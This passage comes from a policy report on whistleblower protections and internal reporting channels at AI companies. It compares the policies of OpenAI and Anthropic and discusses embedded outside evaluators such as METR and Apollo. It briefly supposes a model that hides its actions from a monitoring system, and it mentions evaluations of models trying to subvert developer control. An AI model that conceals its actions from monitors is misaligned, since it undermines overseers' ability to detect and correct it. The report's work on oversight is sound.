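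The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants Congress to protect some public disclosures. Its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would cover employees who go public when reporting internally or to an authority has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the EU's approach. AIWI also wants a ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports.

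The conditions in AIWI's proposal partly address the worry about stolen secrets, because an employee could not simply choose her preferred recipient. But "futile" is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who misjudged it could lose both her job and her case. The proposal also suits public warnings better than routinely sharing drafts and graphs with an evaluator, when nobody has tried an official channel because they don't yet know whether there is a problem.

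A narrower rule could protect disclosures to approved evaluators who have a duty of confidentiality and adequate security. The company would keep its protection against leaks to competitors and the press, and the researcher could get an expert opinion before accusing anyone of endangering the public. Lawmakers would have to decide who approves the evaluators, since a company that could remove one at will could also remove the protection. The rule would cover Korbak's contact with METR only if METR was an approved evaluator and his messages stayed within the rule's terms.

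### Reports and lawsuits so far

No lawsuit or employee report under SB 53's whistleblower chapter appears to be public. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so the attorney general could have received several without outsiders knowing. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general's office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. The new Illinois rules have not taken effect, and nobody can sue under the federal bill because it is not yet law.

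The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that companies are obeying the law. Suppose that in an average year, covered employees across California make ten protected reports, four of them lead to retaliation, and one of those four employees sues. If the cases are independent, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no lawsuits in the first year. Some employees would also settle privately, and others might go to confidential arbitration.

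It is equally weak evidence that employees are too afraid to use the law. Many may not know about the law, may have nothing to report that meets its high threshold, or may have persuaded a manager to fix the problem. Even the attorney general's summary will cover only reports the office has reviewed, so it will miss warnings employees gave to managers or sent to a federal agency.

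## Internal reporting channels and outside evaluators

An employee with a safety concern usually raises it inside the company before considering a regulator. If her manager does not act, the company's reporting policy determines who reads the concern next and whether they learn her name. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI had published a general reporting policy by January 2026.

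### What the companies have published

OpenAI opened its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, while its exit agreements still threatened the vested equity of people who criticised it. It published its reporting policy that October, after the agreements had become a scandal. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) called on the other companies to publish their policies too, and then to show how well the policies worked.

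The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that warns about extreme risks from AI, surveyed companies about whistleblowing for its AI Safety Index, which grades them on safety. In the November 2025 edition, OpenAI pointed to its public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic named three channels for safety concerns on its website and described its confidentiality and anti-retaliation rules to the institute. In July 2025, xAI had told the institute that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to join xAI would also want to read the policy.

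Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published a reporting policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). They may well have working channels, since SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous one.

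The details for OpenAI below come from OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and those for Anthropic from a summary by AIWI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | No, as of January 2026 |
| Who may report? | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluators | Employees at xAI; unknown for the others |
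| What counts? | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | A suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unknown |
| Who reviews it? | The Compliance team, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer | Unknown |
| Does the board hear of it? | If Compliance escalates it | Not as the first recipient | Unknown |
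| How does anonymity work? | Two-way messages through the Integrity Line | A reporting website run by the outside firm NAVEX | Unknown |
| Are use and outcomes public? | No figures appear to be public | No figures appear to be public | No figures appear to be public |

A researcher who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy itself is too weak has no breach to report under Anthropic's published reporting policy. Anthropic says unpublished policies cover other kinds of misconduct. When AIWI reviewed the reporting policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives reports, was Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder. He may judge reports fairly, but a nervous employee would probably prefer a recipient with less at stake.

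AIWI had criticised OpenAI's original three-page policy in detail. It found that the 13-page replacement at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it began the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no way to appeal and no proof that Compliance is independent of OpenAI's lawyers and executives. Only the appendix for the European Union requires OpenAI to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing their identity. The companies that publish no such policy have avoided this kind of scrutiny.

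### Following one concern through OpenAI's channel

Suppose a researcher finds, three weeks before the launch of a new model, that OpenAI's monitoring software misses a third of the cases in which the model hides what it is doing.

OpenAI encourages researchers to raise concerns first in ordinary research and launch meetings, because colleagues there have the background to discuss them. Everyone present then knows who raised the concern, and the person running the meeting may be responsible for the launch date. That person can acknowledge the concern and move on without explicitly rejecting it.

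Next she writes to the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify her, but the finding itself could still reveal who she is if only a few people have seen it.

Compliance reviews her report with "relevant subject matter experts". AIWI could not tell whether these experts come from inside or outside OpenAI. On such a specialised question, they may be the colleagues who built the monitor. Those colleagues are the most likely to recognise her work, and they have a reason to defend the monitor.

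The review is also narrower than a researcher may expect. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI specifies that the review is not a formal investigation. If executives have knowingly accepted the monitor's failures, Compliance can conclude that they have made a business decision and close the case. This is partly reasonable, because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule engineers. But a researcher who thinks the executives are wrong gets no second opinion on whether the failures are acceptable.

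Compliance can escalate a researcher's concern about a launch to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The researcher cannot choose which of the three will hear it, and senior leaders may want the launch to go ahead.

She eventually learns that the review has ended. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Even a 30-day deadline would fall after this launch. If she is dissatisfied, she can go to the California attorney general or Congress without telling OpenAI.

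Nobody along the way has to be hostile for the concern to get lost. Suppose her manager, Compliance, the experts and a senior executive each pass on a valid concern 80 percent of the time. If they act independently, the board committee will hear about

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of valid concerns.

### A board committee or an ombudsman

Employees could avoid those intermediaries by writing directly to the board committee. Tyler Whitmer, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, says the committee formally has enormous power, including the power to block a release. But he doubts that its four part-time directors would stop a product worth billions of dollars, and argues that they need their own staff. Without staff, the directors might have to ask OpenAI's experts to assess an employee's report, so the employee's colleagues would still be judging it.

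Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also have duties to the company it controls. Nine of the 11 sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a member of the safety committee, is one of the two who do not.

An independent ombudsman, a person outside the management chain who receives concerns in confidence and can question staff, could better protect the researcher's identity. The ombudsman could interview ten people about the monitor so that managers could not tell who had complained, and could hire an outside expert to check the result. Each year the ombudsman could also publish how many concerns led to another test, a delay or a written refusal.

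An ombudsman works only if the executives under scrutiny cannot dismiss the ombudsman or cut the office's budget. An ombudsman normally cannot stop a launch, so the most useful arrangement would probably combine one with a board committee that can.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators understand the technical questions and do not set lab employees' pay. For years they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as well as its models, and employees know a lot about both.

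Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the break-in. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether the company had restricted what the evaluators could see. The office also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". An evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have learned of these incidents before TIME did.

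On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The same day, Sam Altman called such access "a great idea" and pledged that OpenAI would provide it too (Koch et al., 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

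Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, said that embedded evaluators would be able to speak directly to employees, but conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun its work and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

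NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed many people in the field. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. An embedded evaluator can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, though readers may have to accept much of it without seeing the evidence.

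Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. In their letter, they urged the company to keep Altman's promise. OpenAI did not drop METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organisations, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The outside evaluators' assignments are limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded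 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. By early December, METR had been inside Anthropic for seven weeks, while OpenAI's programme had just begun.

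### When an evaluator could hear dissent

Researchers would find it easier to talk to an evaluator who interviewed everyone on their team, because no one would have to volunteer or stand out for having a meeting. If six of ten people described the same worry in private, the evaluator could report that it was widespread without naming anyone. Managers who ask for objections in a meeting may never hear about that worry.

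Interviews with staff are useful only if outside evaluators can choose whom to interview, speak to them alone and use what they learn. At OpenAI, only two of the four outside evaluators seem to have permission to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She also told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems with one another.

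OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, though it says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee who seeks out an evaluator on her own is the person who most needs privacy, but even if Apollo withheld her name, OpenAI would learn that somebody wanted to talk.

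A short list of approved employees also makes it easier to guess who said something. If Apollo criticised a test after interviewing five people, managers could trace the criticism much more easily than if it had interviewed 200.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and careful evaluators would look for a second source anyway. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard, which could expose the person who said it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

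OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access and supplies the devices it uses, so an OpenAI employee may reasonably wonder who can read a message to Transluce. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about unreleased models, which are often the ones staff worry about first. But it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly, which gives the directors a source of information that does not pass through Compliance.

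Gyges argues that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff, is not independent enough and can work there only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties may make employees more candid, but they also make it easier to guess an evaluator's source.

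Employees also face a legal risk, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to evaluators. After Korbak and Balesni said that OpenAI had cited their contact with outside groups when it fired them, even an approved conversation could seem dangerous. The approved list may help the employees named on it, who know they are allowed to talk, but everyone else may take it as a warning.

### Independent advice

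An employee who is unsure of her legal position can consult someone who has no duty to her company. The company's own lawyers represent the company, even when they are sympathetic to her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) refers insiders to specialised nonprofits and pro bono lawyers, and it offers grants towards legal defence. A lawyer can advise her on whether a law covers her concern, whether her contract puts her equity at risk, and how to document the problem safely.

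AIWI advises people to get independent legal advice before they escalate a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95 percent of whistleblowers report internally and all whistleblowers face the same risk, internal reporters will account for 95 percent of retaliation cases.

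AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask technical questions of independent experts they help choose. Insiders must not reveal confidential information. A researcher could ask, for example, how dangerous it would be for a monitor to miss a third of deceptive actions, but she could not send the test results. An expert could tell her whether the worry makes sense in general, which might be enough to persuade her to raise it or drop it, but could not confirm that her measurement was right.

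### Written rules on outside contact

The rules that Korbak and his colleagues asked for would fill a gap in OpenAI's reporting policy. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of non-approved communication channels as examples of misconduct, but it does not explain how a researcher gets authorisation to discuss a problem with an evaluator.

Besides listing permitted subjects and channels, written rules could set a deadline for answering requests and require written reasons for refusals. An employee who follows the rules would have evidence in her favour if a manager later objects.

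A company could also write rules that forbid almost all contact with outsiders. Researchers would then know what was allowed, but they would talk to outsiders less. The rules would restore candour only if they permitted a useful amount of contact and managers honoured them.

### Which fears each measure addresses

Nobody has measured the effect of these measures at AI companies, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each one works. The ratings for a board committee and an ombudsman assume that both are actually independent.

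| Measure | Lost money | Lost job | Exposure | Futility | Unclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy against retaliation | Low | Some | Low | Low | Some |
| Anonymous reporting line | Some | Some | Some, less in small teams | Low | Low |
| Direct access to a board committee with its own staff | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Independent ombudsman | Some | Some | High | Some | Some |
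| Evaluators on OpenAI's current terms | Low | Low | Low | Some | Some, for approved staff |
| Evaluators who can interview anyone in private | Low | Some | Some | High | Low |
| Independent legal advice and defence grants | Some | Some | Some | Low | High |
| Anonymous technical advice | Low | Low | High | Some | Low |
| Written rules on outside contact | Low | Some | Low | Low | High |

None of these measures does much to help a researcher who fears losing unvested equity. Anonymity protects her only until someone identifies her, and a defence grant may cover her legal fees but not her lost shares. A company could address this fear by promising in her employment contract that her equity will keep vesting while an independent arbitrator decides whether her dismissal was retaliatory.
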